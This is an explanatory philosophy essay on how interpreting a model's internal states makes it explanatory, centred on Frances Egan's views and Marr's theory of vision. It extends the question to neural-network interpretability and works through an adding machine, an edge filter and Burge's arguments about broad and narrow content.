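# How interpreting internal states makes a computational model an explanation, in cognitive science and in neural networks

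## Formal models, capacities described by meaning, and the gap between them

A computational model in cognitive science is a formal description of how a system turns inputs into outputs, including the function it computes, the steps it takes and the internal states involved. Researchers build these models to explain cognitive capacities such as seeing, reaching for an object or doing arithmetic. But the model and the capacity are described in different terms. A model of early vision consists of operations on arrays of numbers, while the capacity it should explain is a person's ability to see where one surface ends and another begins. To connect the two, researchers usually interpret the model's internal states, treating one as standing for an edge and another for a distance. Philosophers disagree about what this interpretation contributes to the explanation. The same disagreement now arises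 over artificial neural networks, whose internal states researchers routinely describe as representing things.

A cognitive capacity is something that a person or animal can do successfully. "Her arm moved forty centimetres to the left" neutrally describes an event, whereas "she reached the cup" implies that she had a goal and met it. The philosopher Frances Egan points out in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) that theorists of vision and movement assume from the outset that people succeed at these tasks. This success is the explanandum, and the theory is meant to explain how people achieve it. The description of a capacity also involves meaning, or what philosophers call intentionality: to see is to see something, and to add is to operate on numbers. These descriptions come before any theory, since people knew that they could see and add long before there was a model of either.

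The formal model has none of these features. For example, one stage of a well-known model of vision takes light intensities at points in an image and computes how fast the intensity changes from point to point. The formula doesn't refer to vision, and Egan notes that it would describe the same mechanism equally well if the mechanism were part of an auditory system.

### Vehicle and content

Every representation has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical state or structure that has the causal effects, such as the ink on a map or a pattern of firing in a group of neurons. The content is what the vehicle represents, and therefore the condition under which it represents accurately, as Egan explains in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020). If a river shifts its course, an old map of it becomes inaccurate even though the ink hasn't changed.

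Many philosophers reserve "representation" in the full sense for states that can misrepresent. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but they can't be wrong about it, so they don't represent it in this sense.

### The adding machine

The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins, whose chapter *Interpretational Semantics* (1989) starts from a puzzle about calculators. To add is to take two numbers to their sum, but numbers are not states of any physical object. A calculator has buttons and a display, so how can it add? Cummins answered that the machine satisfies a function of its own, *g*, which runs from sequences of button presses to display states. The machine adds because there is an interpretation *I* that pairs presses and displays with numbers in such a way that

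*g*(*x*) = *y* if and only if +(*I*(*x*)) = *I*(*y*).

In words, a sequence of presses leads to a display exactly when the numbers assigned to the presses sum to the number assigned to the display. Cummins compared this arrangement to London's Tower Bridge, where the lower span is the causal process *g*, the upper span is addition, a relation among numbers, and the interpretation connects the two spans at each end.

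Egan adopts this picture. In its simplest form, one mapping takes physical states *p*1, *p*2 and *p*3 to the numbers *n*, *m* and *n* + *m*, and the system is built so that being in the first two states causes it to enter the third. In *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, Egan (1992) sets out a fuller version with two mappings. The realization function groups physical states into the model's computational states, ignoring physical differences that do not matter to the processing. The interpretation function then assigns contents to the computational states.

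Suppose a machine has two input wheels and one output wheel, connected by gears. Each wheel clicks into one of ten stops, 36 degrees apart, with enough play that it may rest a degree or two to either side. The realization function assigns each stop a letter from *a* to *j*, regardless of the play. The interpretation function maps *a* to 0, *b* to 1, and so on up to 9.

| | Physical state | Computational state | Content |
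|---|---|---|---|
| First input wheel | resting at 71° | *c* | 2 |
| Second input wheel | resting at 110° | *d* | 3 |
| Output wheel | driven to 179° | *f* | 5 |

If the input wheels use only the stops *a* to *e*, there are twenty-five possible settings. A list of twenty-five lines therefore predicts everything the output wheel will do: *c* and *d* give *f*, *b* and *b* give *c*, and so on. Someone with this list and a drawing of the gears could explain every movement of the machine without suspecting that it had anything to do with sums. (The degrees are an observer's measurements of the wheels, not something the wheels stand for.)

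This person would not know that the machine adds. Cummins imagines archaeologists who dig up such a device and know from documents that it is an adding machine. They can turn the handle, but they can't enter a problem or read off an answer until they find an interpretation under which the movements correspond to sums. Printed labels would not be enough, since somebody might have mislabelled the buttons, and the archaeologists would then have to look for the mapping that fits.

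The interpretation also lets us call an output a mistake. Suppose the maker cut one gear badly, so that *c* and *d* always drive the output wheel to *g*. The gears still determine the machine's movements, and a list with one altered line predicts them perfectly. The output is a wrong sum only if *c*, *d* and *g* stand for 2, 3 and 6.

However, a mapping alone cannot supply this standard. For Cummins, representing numbers is just matching addition under some interpretation, so a machine that matches it badly represents numbers badly, or not at all. He compares this to a failed bridge-playing program in which the programmer meant a data structure to represent the opponent's hand, but it did not work. We can call the faulty machine's output an error only if we already take adding to be its task.

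The mapping is also not unique. If the stops *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* stand for 1, 2, 4, 8, doubling with each further stop, the sound version of the machine multiplies. The stops *c*, *d* and *f* now stand for 4, 8 and 32, and 4 × 8 = 32. Egan accepts that a system typically allows several interpretations, and holds that theorists choose the one that answers their original question.

### Marr's three levels

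Much of this debate uses a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr's *Vision* (1982), which distinguishes three levels at which we must understand an information-processing device. Marr's example is a cash register. The top level, which he called computational theory, is what the device does and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because it follows from what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for the goods in two piles costs the same as paying for them all at once, and a refund cancels a purchase. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm, for instance Arabic numerals and the rule of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the register's transistors. Roughly, the realization function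 maps the bottom level to the middle one, and the interpretation function maps the middle level to the top.

### Narrow and broad content

An interpretation may depend only on what is inside a system, or also on what surrounds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines narrow content as content that an individual's intrinsic properties completely determine, so any exact duplicate of the individual must share it, whatever its environment. Broad, or wide, content depends partly on the environment, so two physical duplicates can differ in it, for example if one grew up among lakes of water and the other among lakes of a different liquid that looks just like it.

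### Hidden states and what they "represent"

An artificial neural network is a program that turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers, layer by layer. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights learned in training, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function. A list that a layer produces between the input and the output is called a hidden state, and the numbers in it are called activations. As a language model processes a text, it typically computes one hidden state at each layer for every word or fragment of a word.

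Researchers call these states representations in two senses that are easily confused. In the looser sense, which *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) describes as the usual one in the field, a representation is a transformed version of the input that keeps the information needed for the task. Almost any useful hidden state qualifies, so calling it a representation in this sense implies nothing about what it means. In the stronger sense, some part of a hidden state represents a particular property.

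*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews early studies of text-processing networks that provide an example of the stronger claim. Researchers inspected neurons one at a time and found some that tracked quotations, brackets or the length of a line. Suppose one such neuron's activation is near 1 inside quotation marks and near 0 elsewhere. Saying that the neuron represents being inside a quotation gives it a content, and so a condition of accuracy. If the activation stayed near 1 for a page after the quotation had closed, the neuron would misrepresent the text, even though the network had done every multiplication correctly.

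The vehicle need not be a single neuron. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formally states a common hypothesis, that a hidden state *h* is a sum of vectors, one for each concept it encodes, so that *h* = *c*1 + *c*2 + … + *cn*. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a different suggestion, that a vehicle is a set of points in the space of possible activations. Either way, researchers need something like a realization function for the network, a rule that specifies which differences between hidden states matter.

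They also need a reason to assign one content rather than another. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adapts three criteria from earlier philosophical work. The activations must correlate with the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. The quotation neuron meets the first criterion if its activation rises and falls with the quotation marks. It meets the second only if later steps depend on it, for example to decide when to produce a closing mark. Much of the evidence about networks is relevant only to the first criterion. This includes results from probes, which are small models that researchers train to predict a property from hidden states. Barez and colleagues therefore urge caution about what to infer from the mere presence of information in a network.

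What a state represents can remain an open question even when the state clearly carries information that the network uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks what would make a state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things, since the two so often occur together. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes that anyone who makes the stronger claim that a state represents something must explain what determines its content.

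### What the interpretation adds

Anyone who has a neural network's weights and input can calculate each activation in turn, all the way to the output. It is therefore harder to suppose that talk of content stands in for undiscovered causes in a network than in a brain. This raises the question of what an interpretation adds to a model that already predicts every state change.

Saying what internal states stand for may add nothing to an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* attributes a view of this kind to Stephen Stich and Hartry Field, who grant that mental states have contents but ask what a scientific psychology gains by mentioning them. If the mind runs on the formal properties of its states, as an adding machine runs on its gears, content seems to do nothing. But the theory was supposed to explain adding or seeing, and a list of wheel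 positions describes neither. Egan makes this objection to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who considers calling a structure a representation of an edge only an informal way of speaking. She argues that without an account of what the states stand for, the theory no longer describes a cognitive capacity.

Egan's own answer, in a summary of her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), is that talk of representation is "connective tissue" between the causal processes in the model and the capacity as people ordinarily describe it. It also lets a theorist classify runs of a process as accurate or mistaken. On her view, content belongs to an informal gloss outside the theory, and the theory is already sufficient to explain the organism's success. She has to show that it is sufficient without the gloss, even though the theorist needed a description in terms of meaning to say what the theory was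 for.

The third answer is that content is part of the cause, or at least part of the explanation. In the strongest version, a state's content explains why the next state occurs. Egan objects that computational processes are not sensitive to meaning; the output wheel turns because of the teeth on the gears, whatever the stops stand for. Other versions are more cautious. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts that content belongs in a theory only if changing it would change what the system does or how it does it, and argues that some research on the brain passes this test. Oron Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, argues that content helps determine which mathematical function a system computes. If so, nobody could finish the model before interpreting it. The gears alone don't determine whether the machine with three wheels adds or multiplies; that would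 also depend on what its states stand for in the setting where somebody uses it.

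## Analysis of computational theories: how an interpretation justifies a model

Egan agrees that the gears alone don't determine what the stops stand for. Her 1992 paper builds on this point with a five-step argument about what an interpretation is for. Her evidence is how scientists write computational theories, specifically how they distinguish states and where they mention meaning.

1. A computational theory uses the realization function to sort a system's states by their formal features. Two states belong to one type if the formal operations treat them alike, whatever they stand for.
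2. The questions that define a field of psychology mention meaning. People ask how a child works out a sum, or how we see the shape of a cup.
3. Nothing in the formal description is yet a sum or a sighting. The processes in a theory of mental arithmetic turn out to be addition and multiplication only under an interpretation on which some internal states stand for numbers.
4. A suitable interpretation therefore shows that the theory answers the question that prompted it.
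5. Step 1 sorted the states without any interpretation, so the interpretation is not part of the theory. A state could have had another content, or none, and still have been the same computational state.

Step 1 is the most disputed. Theorists often call a state "the representation of depth" long before they know its formal details, which suggests that they identify it by its content. Egan treats such phrases as pointing to a state, much as "whoever left this umbrella" points to a person without describing them. A computational theory implies that a full formal description exists, because nobody could program the process without one. Once theorists have that description, they no longer need the phrase to pick out the state.

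Steps 3 and 4 describe the bridging role of content, which we use to show that a formally described process is an exercise of the capacity we wanted to explain. This justification is limited. Egan says that an interpretation shows how a device *could* perform the task, and plausibly how it does if there is no competing account. Interpreting a program as adding is no evidence that children add in the same way. It shows only that the program would explain their adding if they did add that way.

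### Maxwell's fluid and the demand for directness

Egan compares the interpretation to an analogy James Clerk Maxwell used in physics. Maxwell represented Michael Faraday's lines of electric and magnetic force as a liquid flowing through tubes. The analogy made electromagnetism easier to understand because its unfamiliar laws match the familiar mechanical laws that govern the liquid. An interpretation similarly matches a theory's computational states with features of a familiar domain, such as numbers or surfaces, so we can follow the process by thinking about sums or surfaces instead of symbols.

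On this view, the rival interpretations that Egan accepts are not a problem. The theorist has described a possible visual system as long as the mechanism has a consistent and direct interpretation in terms of things seen, even if somebody could also interpret it as calculating the batting averages of the New York Mets.

The comparison with Maxwell's fluid works less well for the bridging role, which Egan lists as a second benefit of interpretation, alongside intelligibility. A psychologist who drops all mention of numbers can no longer show that the theory is about arithmetic. Maxwell's fluid had no similar role because he was not trying to explain liquids, so physicists could stop mentioning the tubes and still have answers to their questions about magnets.

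She also requires that the interpretation map states to appropriate contents "in a fairly direct way", and concedes that it is notoriously hard to say exactly what this means. The three-wheel machine shows why she needs such a condition. Suppose we replace its output wheel with one that has twenty-five stops, one for each pair of input settings, so that the machine merely records its input. We could still draw up a table that assigns 5 to the stop for 2 and 3, 5 to the stop for 1 and 4, and so on. Every output would then be a correct sum, though we would have done the adding ourselves when we wrote the table. A rule that allowed only one stop for each number would exclude this table, but it would not settle in general how much of a computation an interpretation may supply.

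### Marr's filter, with numbers

Egan's main example is the first stage of Marr's theory of vision, a filter that he attributed to the retina. The filter computes ∇²*G* * *I*(*x*, *y*), where

∇²*G*(*r*) = −(1/πσ⁴) (1 − *r*²/2σ²) exp(−*r*²/2σ²).

Here *I*(*x*, *y*) is the light intensity at a point in the image. *G* is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped set of weights of width σ, and *r* is the distance from its centre. The Laplacian, ∇², adds the second derivatives in the *x* and *y* directions. The asterisk stands for convolution, which centres the weights on each point in turn, multiplies each nearby intensity by its weight, and adds up the results.

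The Gaussian blurs the image to remove speckle. The Laplacian then measures how quickly the slope of the blurred intensity changes. Egan describes the output as the rate of change of intensity, which is strictly the slope itself. The difference matters for finding edges because the slope peaks halfway up a step in brightness, where it stops rising and starts to fall, so the output passes through zero there. Marr and Hildreth (1980), in *Theory of edge detection*, look for these zero-crossings with filters of several widths, because intensity changes in natural images occur over a wide range of scales.

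We can show how the filter works on a one-dimensional strip of ten points that is dark on the left and light on the right, with some speckle throughout. The weights ¼, ½ and ¼ approximate the Gaussian, and the second difference approximates the Laplacian. The second difference is the left neighbour minus twice the point plus the right neighbour.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
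|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 48 | 52 | 48 | 52 | 48 |
| Smoothed | | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | |
| Output | | | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | | |

At position 5 the smoothed value is (8 + 2 × 12 + 48)/4 = 20, and the output is 10 − 2 × 20 + 40 = 10. The output changes sign once, between positions 5 and 6, where the dark part meets the light part. Without smoothing, the second differences of the raw intensities change sign five times, and four of those changes are due to speckle.

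We can describe what happened in the strip in three ways, which Egan distinguishes in her later work. The first gives the states *mathematical content*, meaning the arguments and values of the function the mechanism computes. At position 5, the input stands for the number 12 and the output for the number 10.

The second description concerns the environment. Matter is cohesive, so depth varies smoothly almost everywhere in a scene. Sharp changes in intensity that appear in the same place at several scales therefore tend to mark a physical feature, such as the boundary of an object or a change in reflectance or lighting. These facts explain why the computation is useful to an animal. If light behaved very differently, the filter would still compute the same function, but its output might not help the animal see.

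The third description gives the states *cognitive content*, which comes from the domain of the capacity we are explaining. For vision, the filter's inputs stand for light intensities, its outputs for sudden changes in them, and later states for edges. Egan notes that Marr was slow to interpret states as edges. He used "edge" and "bar" as names for early structures but warned that, individually, these do not reliably correspond to object boundaries. She thinks the first good candidate for representing something in the outside world is a later structure that combines the outputs of several filters. The University of Edinburgh's *Zero Crossing Detector*, a guide to image processing, similarly recommends thinking of the method as a feature detector, since some zero-crossings are hard to associate with any edge.

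Marr called the formula, from a computational point of view, "a precise specification of what the retina does", though he added that the retina does much else. Egan cites this to support step 1. Other philosophers, including Tyler Burge, hold that Marr's theory identifies states by what they represent in the environment. Egan replies that they have mistaken Marr's exposition for the theory. Her case is strong for the filter but weaker for later stages, where the theory is about three-dimensional shape and no comparably simple formula is available.

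### The reaching model

A second example comes from Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's 2005 book on how the brain controls reaching. As Egan describes their model, it has three computations. The first takes information about the joints and muscles and gives the position of the hand, *X*ee, in the coordinates of the visual field. The second subtracts this from the position of the target to get a difference vector:

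*X*t − *X*ee = *X*dv.

The third turns the difference vector into changes in the joint angles. If the hand is at (10, 20) and the cup at (40, 25), in centimetres, the difference vector is (30, 5), and the system moves the hand to reduce it to zero. Egan points out that a sailor could do the same subtraction to plot a course. If the sailor knows the distance and bearing from the home port to both the ship and a buried treasure, subtracting the first vector from the second gives the course from the ship to the treasure. The sailor's and the motor system's computations have the same mathematical content but different cognitive content.

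### Theory proper and intentional gloss

In 2014 Egan distinguished two parts of a computational account. The *theory proper* consists of the function, the algorithm, the vehicles and the processes that operate on them, and general facts about the normal environment. The *intentional gloss* is the informal description, in terms of cognitive content, that accompanies the theory.

In 1992 Egan treated the environmental facts as further assumptions that a theorist could add to a computational theory. She later made them part of the theory proper, so she can claim that it is sufficient to explain why an animal succeeds. On this account, the visual system computes a certain function, and in surroundings like ours this helps to locate boundaries. In her summary of the 2025 book, Egan calls these facts the theory's ecological component and includes among them the correlations between internal structures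 and things in the environment.

The account of mathematical content also changed. The 1992 paper says a theory describes inputs and outputs without reference to meaning. According to the 2014 paper, computational states have their mathematical contents essentially, because to say that a mechanism computes a function is to treat its inputs and outputs as representing the function's arguments and values. The 2025 summary, however, says there is little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors.

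Egan puts cognitive content in the gloss because the choice of content depends partly on what the theorist wants to explain. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which are usually flies. The state in its visual system that triggers the snap correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. Replying to a comment on her summary, Egan says that a theorist might choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain its survival, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works. Causes, correlations and the way the system uses the state limit the choice but still leave more than one option.

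Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, finds this unpersuasive. If we can't say exactly what an animal's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that their content depends entirely on our interests. Their content may just be less precise than our words. The frog example is decisive only if a content must be fully determinate to belong in a theory, which a defender of real but imprecise contents would deny.

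### When a state is mistaken

The gloss also has a normative role, because it lets us call a state mistaken, as the numbers assigned to the badly cut gears do. Suppose the strip of ten intensities comes from a blank wall in the evening sun, and the step in the middle is the border of a shadow. The filter's outputs are the same as before, and all are correct values of the function. But if a later state stands for the boundary of an object, it is mistaken, because there is no such boundary on the wall. Egan concludes that a mechanism misrepresents in this sense only relative to a task, which here is seeing what is where. The mechanism computes its usual function, but in unusual conditions this is not enough to accomplish the task.

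Whether the state is accurate depends on which content we assign to it. Egan also writes that Marr's edge structure represents a change in depth, surface orientation, illumination or reflectance. A shadow's border is a change in illumination, so on this broader reading the state produced by the shadow on the wall is accurate. The standard for error therefore has to come from the capacity being explained. An animal that needs to find the boundaries of objects makes a mistake when it walks around shadows as if they were obstacles, however broadly a theorist describes its internal states.

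A mechanism can also compute its function incorrectly. If a fault made the filter produce 30 at position 5, where the function has the value 10, the output would be an error even by the standard of mathematical content. Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, quotes a similar example from Egan, in which a hand overshoots a cup because the motor system miscalculated the difference vector. He objects that a miscalculation alone cannot explain why the hand misses the cup. If a brain region got the square root of 75 wrong, this would be relevant only if 75 were, say, an estimate of depth, and then the region seems to represent depth after all. Egan can answer that the ecological component already links the vehicle to depth, by stating that the two normally correlate and that the vehicle helps to guide the arm. This link explains why the hand overshoots, but it does not by itself make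 the vehicle an *estimate* of depth, something that could be wrong. Egan leaves the description of the vehicle as an estimate to the gloss.

### Between Fodor and Chomsky

Egan's view is easier to understand when compared with two opposed positions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held the first, that cognitive science is mostly about "intentional states as such". On this view, a state's content is essential to it, so a state with a different content would be a different kind of state. Egan says the position also holds that states can misrepresent, and that some natural relation, such as a causal connection or an evolutionary function, fixes what they represent. Much of the position's appeal is its promise that cognitive science will show how meaning arises from things that have none.

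Egan accepts only the claim about misrepresentation, and only relative to a task. She grants that the claim about essential content is somewhat plausible for beliefs, since everyday psychology can pick out a belief only by saying what it is about, but computational theories can also pick out states formally. She also thinks that a theory of meaning should not posit states with built-in meaning, because it would then assume what it is supposed to explain.

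Orlandi replies that the argument against essential content begs the question. Egan's reason for it is that the same kind of state could have had a different content in a different system, for instance in hearing instead of vision. Whether a state in the auditory system that fits the same formula is *the same kind of state* is exactly what the two sides disagree about. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, and for Orlandi what matters is what the device measures in its setting. Egan's answer has to come from scientific practice. She argues that computational theorists do group mechanisms by function, because they already understand functions such as vector subtraction and can use that knowledge wherever one turns up. This shows that there is a useful formal way to sort states. It doesn't show that a science of vision has no use for another. (Egan's thought experiment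 about Visua, a visual mechanism with a physical twin in a world where light behaves differently, tests the same point.)

Chomsky takes the opposite view from Fodor. He writes that Marr's theory uses no notion like content, and that it is not meaningful to ask about the content of a frog's "representation of" a fly. In his view, "representation" labels a type of internal structure, and a real rotating cube, brief flashes on a screen or imagination may all produce the same structure. Talk of the system solving problems or making errors belongs to the informal presentation of the theory and reflects our parochial interests.

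Egan agrees with Chomsky that edges and errors don't belong in the theory proper. But she objects that intelligent systems have all sorts of intermediate states, and his usage would make every one of them a representation. Her main objection is that he can't show that the theory describes a capacity without talking about success and error. She sees no reason why science shouldn't explain what interests us, even if our interest is parochial.

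### Whether mathematical content is content

In 2014, Egan could say, against Chomsky, that the theory proper does treat states as representations of mathematical objects. Facchin argues that this creates a new problem. Because mathematical contents belong to the theory, Egan cannot exempt them from the usual demands on content the way she exempts contents about edges. Mathematical contents should be determinate, and we should be able to explain in non-semantic terms how states come to have them.

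Facchin doubts that they meet either demand. Suppose a device takes two inputs that we can interpret as numbers from 1 to 9, and gives outputs that we can interpret as their sums. We can equally well interpret its states as US presidents. When the device adds 7 and 9 to get 16, it also maps Jackson and Harrison, the seventh and ninth presidents, to Lincoln, the sixteenth. If the mere possibility of an interpretation gives the states their contents, they represent both numbers and presidents. He also thinks Egan's account is circular. Egan seems to say that a system computes a function because its states represent the function's arguments and values, and that they represent those things because of what the system computes.

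According to Shagrir, Egan replies in the 2025 book that such deviant interpretations are not explanatory, because the purpose of mathematical content is to characterize the causal organization behind the capacity. Her reply seems right for the presidents example. We can predict that Jackson and Harrison will lead to Lincoln only by adding 7 and 9, so we learn nothing about the device from the second interpretation that we didn't learn from the first. Shagrir's own example, a circuit that we can interpret as computing either "and" or "or", is harder to dismiss.

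This reply draws on an analogy with measurement, which Orlandi describes. When we say that an object has a mass of seven grams, we map a physical magnitude onto a scale of numbers. The mapping works because masses and numbers share a structure, but the object's mass is not about the number seven. Egan treats the relation between a brain state and a number in the same way. The analogy weakens both of Facchin's complaints. Being able to express a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit does not make it indeterminate in any troubling way, and we can measure a stone's mass without a theory of how the stone comes to refer to a number.

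But Orlandi asks whether mathematical content deserves to be called content if the relation is like measurement. A stone can't misrepresent its own mass. Some of Egan's allies would give up the term. Coelho Mollo (2017), in *Content Pragmatism Defended*, supports her view of cognitive content but considers mathematical content an unnecessary complication. Most of her account would survive without it, since the function and the causal organization would remain. Her reply to Chomsky would be weaker, though. If states "represent" numbers only as a stone's mass does, the theory proper contains no representation in the full sense, as he said, and their remaining disagreement is about how important the gloss is.

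Facchin's second argument concerns artificial networks. A deep image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each of a set of labels. Its designers know what kind of function it computes and can inspect every weight. Yet researchers were surprised to find that tiny changes to an image, sometimes to a single pixel, could make a classifier confidently choose the wrong label. The same altered image often causes errors in other classifiers with different weights and layers. Because the errors follow a pattern while the mathematical contents vary from network to network, Facchin concludes that mathematical contents don't explain the pattern. He argues that the proposed explanations rely on cognitive content. One is that networks fail to distinguish between looking like a thing and appearing to be that thing, as a plush tiger looks like a tiger without appearing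 to be one.

The argument shows that someone can have all of a network's numbers and still lack an explanation. It is less clear that the missing part is cognitive content. Facchin's other example is the proposal that classifiers rely on features that predict the label well but that a small alteration can destroy. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues defined these features mathematically, and their usefulness depends on regularities in the images, which sounds like Egan's ecological component rather than cognitive content. Facchin rejects this reading because the errors carry over between networks with different training data, but different sets of photographs may contain many of the same regularities. His stronger point is that what counts as a small alteration depends on which images look alike to people, and without that standard we would not call the new label an error.

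### Noise and idealization

Some critics doubt that the formal model is true of the brain, whatever its states stand for. In *Representationalism Defended*, Matthen accepts the distinction between mathematical and cognitive content but rejects Egan's view that cognitive content is a gloss. In his published response, which Egan quotes, he adds that neural networks are "far too jittery" to compute a precise difference vector. He also argues that we cannot understand human motor control without knowing about human joints, eyes and evolutionary history, so the explanation cannot be neutral about the environment.

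Egan, in *Explaining Representation*, answers that pocket calculators are noisy too, and that any physical system computes a function only under idealization. If no neural structure could compute the function even approximately, the model would be wrong. She agrees that theorists must study the environment to work out what a system computes, and her theory proper includes facts about it. Why humans have this motor system and not another is a question for evolutionary biology, and she doubts that representation would help to answer it, just as it doesn't explain why some animals have compound eyes. These replies answer the objections she quotes, but not the view she suspects lies behind them, that a theory of perception has to explain how things seem to the perceiver in terms of contents continuous with those of experience. She regards that as a separate project.

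Michael Kirchhoff takes the point about idealization further in *The Idealized Mind* (2025), where he argues that Egan mistakes the model for the system it describes. His *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, on the Brains Blog, identifies three idealizations in Marr's formula. The formula treats the input as continuous and free of noise. It uses a convolution over an infinite domain, which no set of neurons could carry out, and its Laplacian assumes unlimited precision. Physicists who use the ideal gas law do not conclude that the molecules in a real gas exert no forces on each other, and by the same reasoning, Kirchhoff says, we should not conclude that the visual system computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian.

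Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, replies that an idealized model can still be a literal, approximately true description. Otherwise laptops would not compute either, since they are also subject to noise. The strip of ten points supports her. The smoothing and differencing in the table amount to applying the weights ¼, 0, −½, 0 and ¼ to five neighbouring points, a finite calculation that a simple circuit could carry out with limited precision. A retina that did something similar would compute a function close to Marr's, though not identical to it.

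Kirchhoff's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a system may be *interpretable* as computing a function without actually computing it. Egan asks what more computing a function could require than a causal organization that can be interpreted that way, since we can't put the mathematics itself into the world. Her reply depends on which interpretations we admit, and so on her unfinished account of what makes an interpretation direct.

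### Starting from a question about meaning

A commenter on Egan's 2025 summary, who signs as Wolfgang, worries instead that interests and interpretation guide the theorist's work from the start, in which case Egan cannot confine them to a gloss. Egan says that the theorist begins with a capacity described in terms of meaning. The theorist then uses this description to decide which correlations matter. Even calling something a prey-catching mechanism interprets it, Wolfgang argues, because we could also describe the same processes in chemical terms.

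She replies that the explanandum is intentional but that the explanation need not be. This is logically right, since we may ask why a soup tastes salty and get an answer about sodium ions. In *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan responds to critics who hold that neuroscientists need content to find the vehicles. She makes a related distinction between a content and a stimulus that correlates with neural activity, which only helps to determine the content. She also argues that a provisional content can guide research without becoming part of the finished theory, and that theorists want their theories to hold in settings where a particular gloss would not apply.

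Still, the theorist's question shapes the theory proper. A visual filter's output correlates with countless things, including the time of day and the weather, but the ecological component lists object boundaries because the theorist is explaining sight. Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, quotes Egan's statement in her 2025 book that "the theory needs the gloss to show that the debt has been settled". The debt is the one that our commonsense understanding owes for its talk of meaning. This is consistent with Egan's claim that the theory is sufficient without the gloss, just as a proof can be valid before anyone has checked it. But by itself, the theory proper explains only that certain internal states reliably correlate with boundaries and guide the animal around them. We draw on the original description of the capacity when we judge that this amounts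 to *seeing* the boundaries and that a collision with a glass door is a failure to see.

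## Thought experiments about physical duplicates: broad or narrow content

Egan and Orlandi disagree about whether a state in an auditory system could be the same kind of state as one in a visual system. Philosophers often approach such questions by imagining a physical duplicate of a system in different surroundings and asking whether the two would be in the same states according to a given theory. The systems are alike inside, so if the theory classifies their states differently, its categories must depend partly on the surroundings.

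Philosophers use *individualism* for the view that physical duplicates share all their psychological states. A separate question is whether the duplicates' states represent the same things, as they must if content is narrow but need not if it is broad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people would probably say at first that all content is narrow because, as Descartes argued, it seems conceivable that we could have the same perceptions and beliefs in a very different world.

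Thought experiments by Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge turned many philosophers against this view. In one of Burge's, a man named Burt believes he has arthritis in his thigh, unaware that arthritis is a disease of the joints. His duplicate lives in a community where people also use "arthritis" for a disease of the long bones of the leg. Both men say "I have arthritis in my thigh", but Burt's belief is false and his duplicate's is true. The beliefs therefore seem to differ in content, even though the men's brains are identical.

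Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, argues that psychologists would not have to classify the two beliefs differently. She borrows a case from the philosopher Brian Loar. Suppose we find a diary and don't know whether its author lived on Earth or on a planet where a different liquid fills the lakes. One entry says there will be no swimming today because the water is too rough. We can explain why the author stayed ashore, and predict what she would do on a calmer day, without knowing which liquid she had in mind. The words we use to report a belief may depend on the believer's surroundings even if the explanation of her behavior does not.

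### Burge's argument from Marr

Burge's other argument relies on scientific practice, so Loar's diary does not answer it. In *Individualism and Psychology* (1986), Burge observes that psychologists commonly attribute states that represent a person's surroundings. His main example is Marr's theory of vision. Egan sets out Burge's reasoning in seven steps, roughly as follows.

1. Marr's theory describes visual states in terms of what they represent.
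2. What the basic states represent depends on the physical things that normally cause them.
3. If those normal causes had been different, the states would have represented something else.
4. We can conceive of surroundings, perhaps with different optical laws, that would produce exactly the same physical events in a person's eyes and nervous system.
5. A person there could have the same internal physical history as a person here, and yet have visual states with different contents.
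6. Marr's theory sorts some visual states by their contents.
7. The theory therefore places physical duplicates in different states, and individualism is false of it.

Marr's method gives step 2 some support. People see certain silhouettes as solid objects, and Marr proposed that the visual system represents solids as "generalized cones", the surfaces made by moving a cross-section along an axis. He defended this proposal with facts about objects and their images, for instance that points close together in the image are close together on the object (Francescotti 1991, *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*). Burge infers that, under Marr's theory, a species that dealt successfully with different visible properties would have different representations, even if its physical mechanisms were the same as ours. In a later interview with Muñoz-Suárez, Burge says that perceptual psychologists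 had relied on this view without stating it.

Francescotti objects that a theorist can use a fact to identify a state without that fact being part of what the state is. A doctor may identify a parasite from the patient's travels, for example, but the travels do not make it that species of parasite. Francescotti adds that even a theory that equated visual states with brain states would have to mention the environment to explain why the visual system works in some conditions and fails in total darkness. He concludes that Marr's theory is neutral between broad and narrow content.

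Egan disputes step 1 instead, since she regards Marr's talk of content as exposition. She also imagines moving a person to surroundings where, by Burge's reasoning, the person's visual states would have different contents. Burge would have to accept that a different theory of early vision was now true of that person. Egan finds this implausible, because the person's visual system would still compute the same functions, using the same algorithms and neurons.

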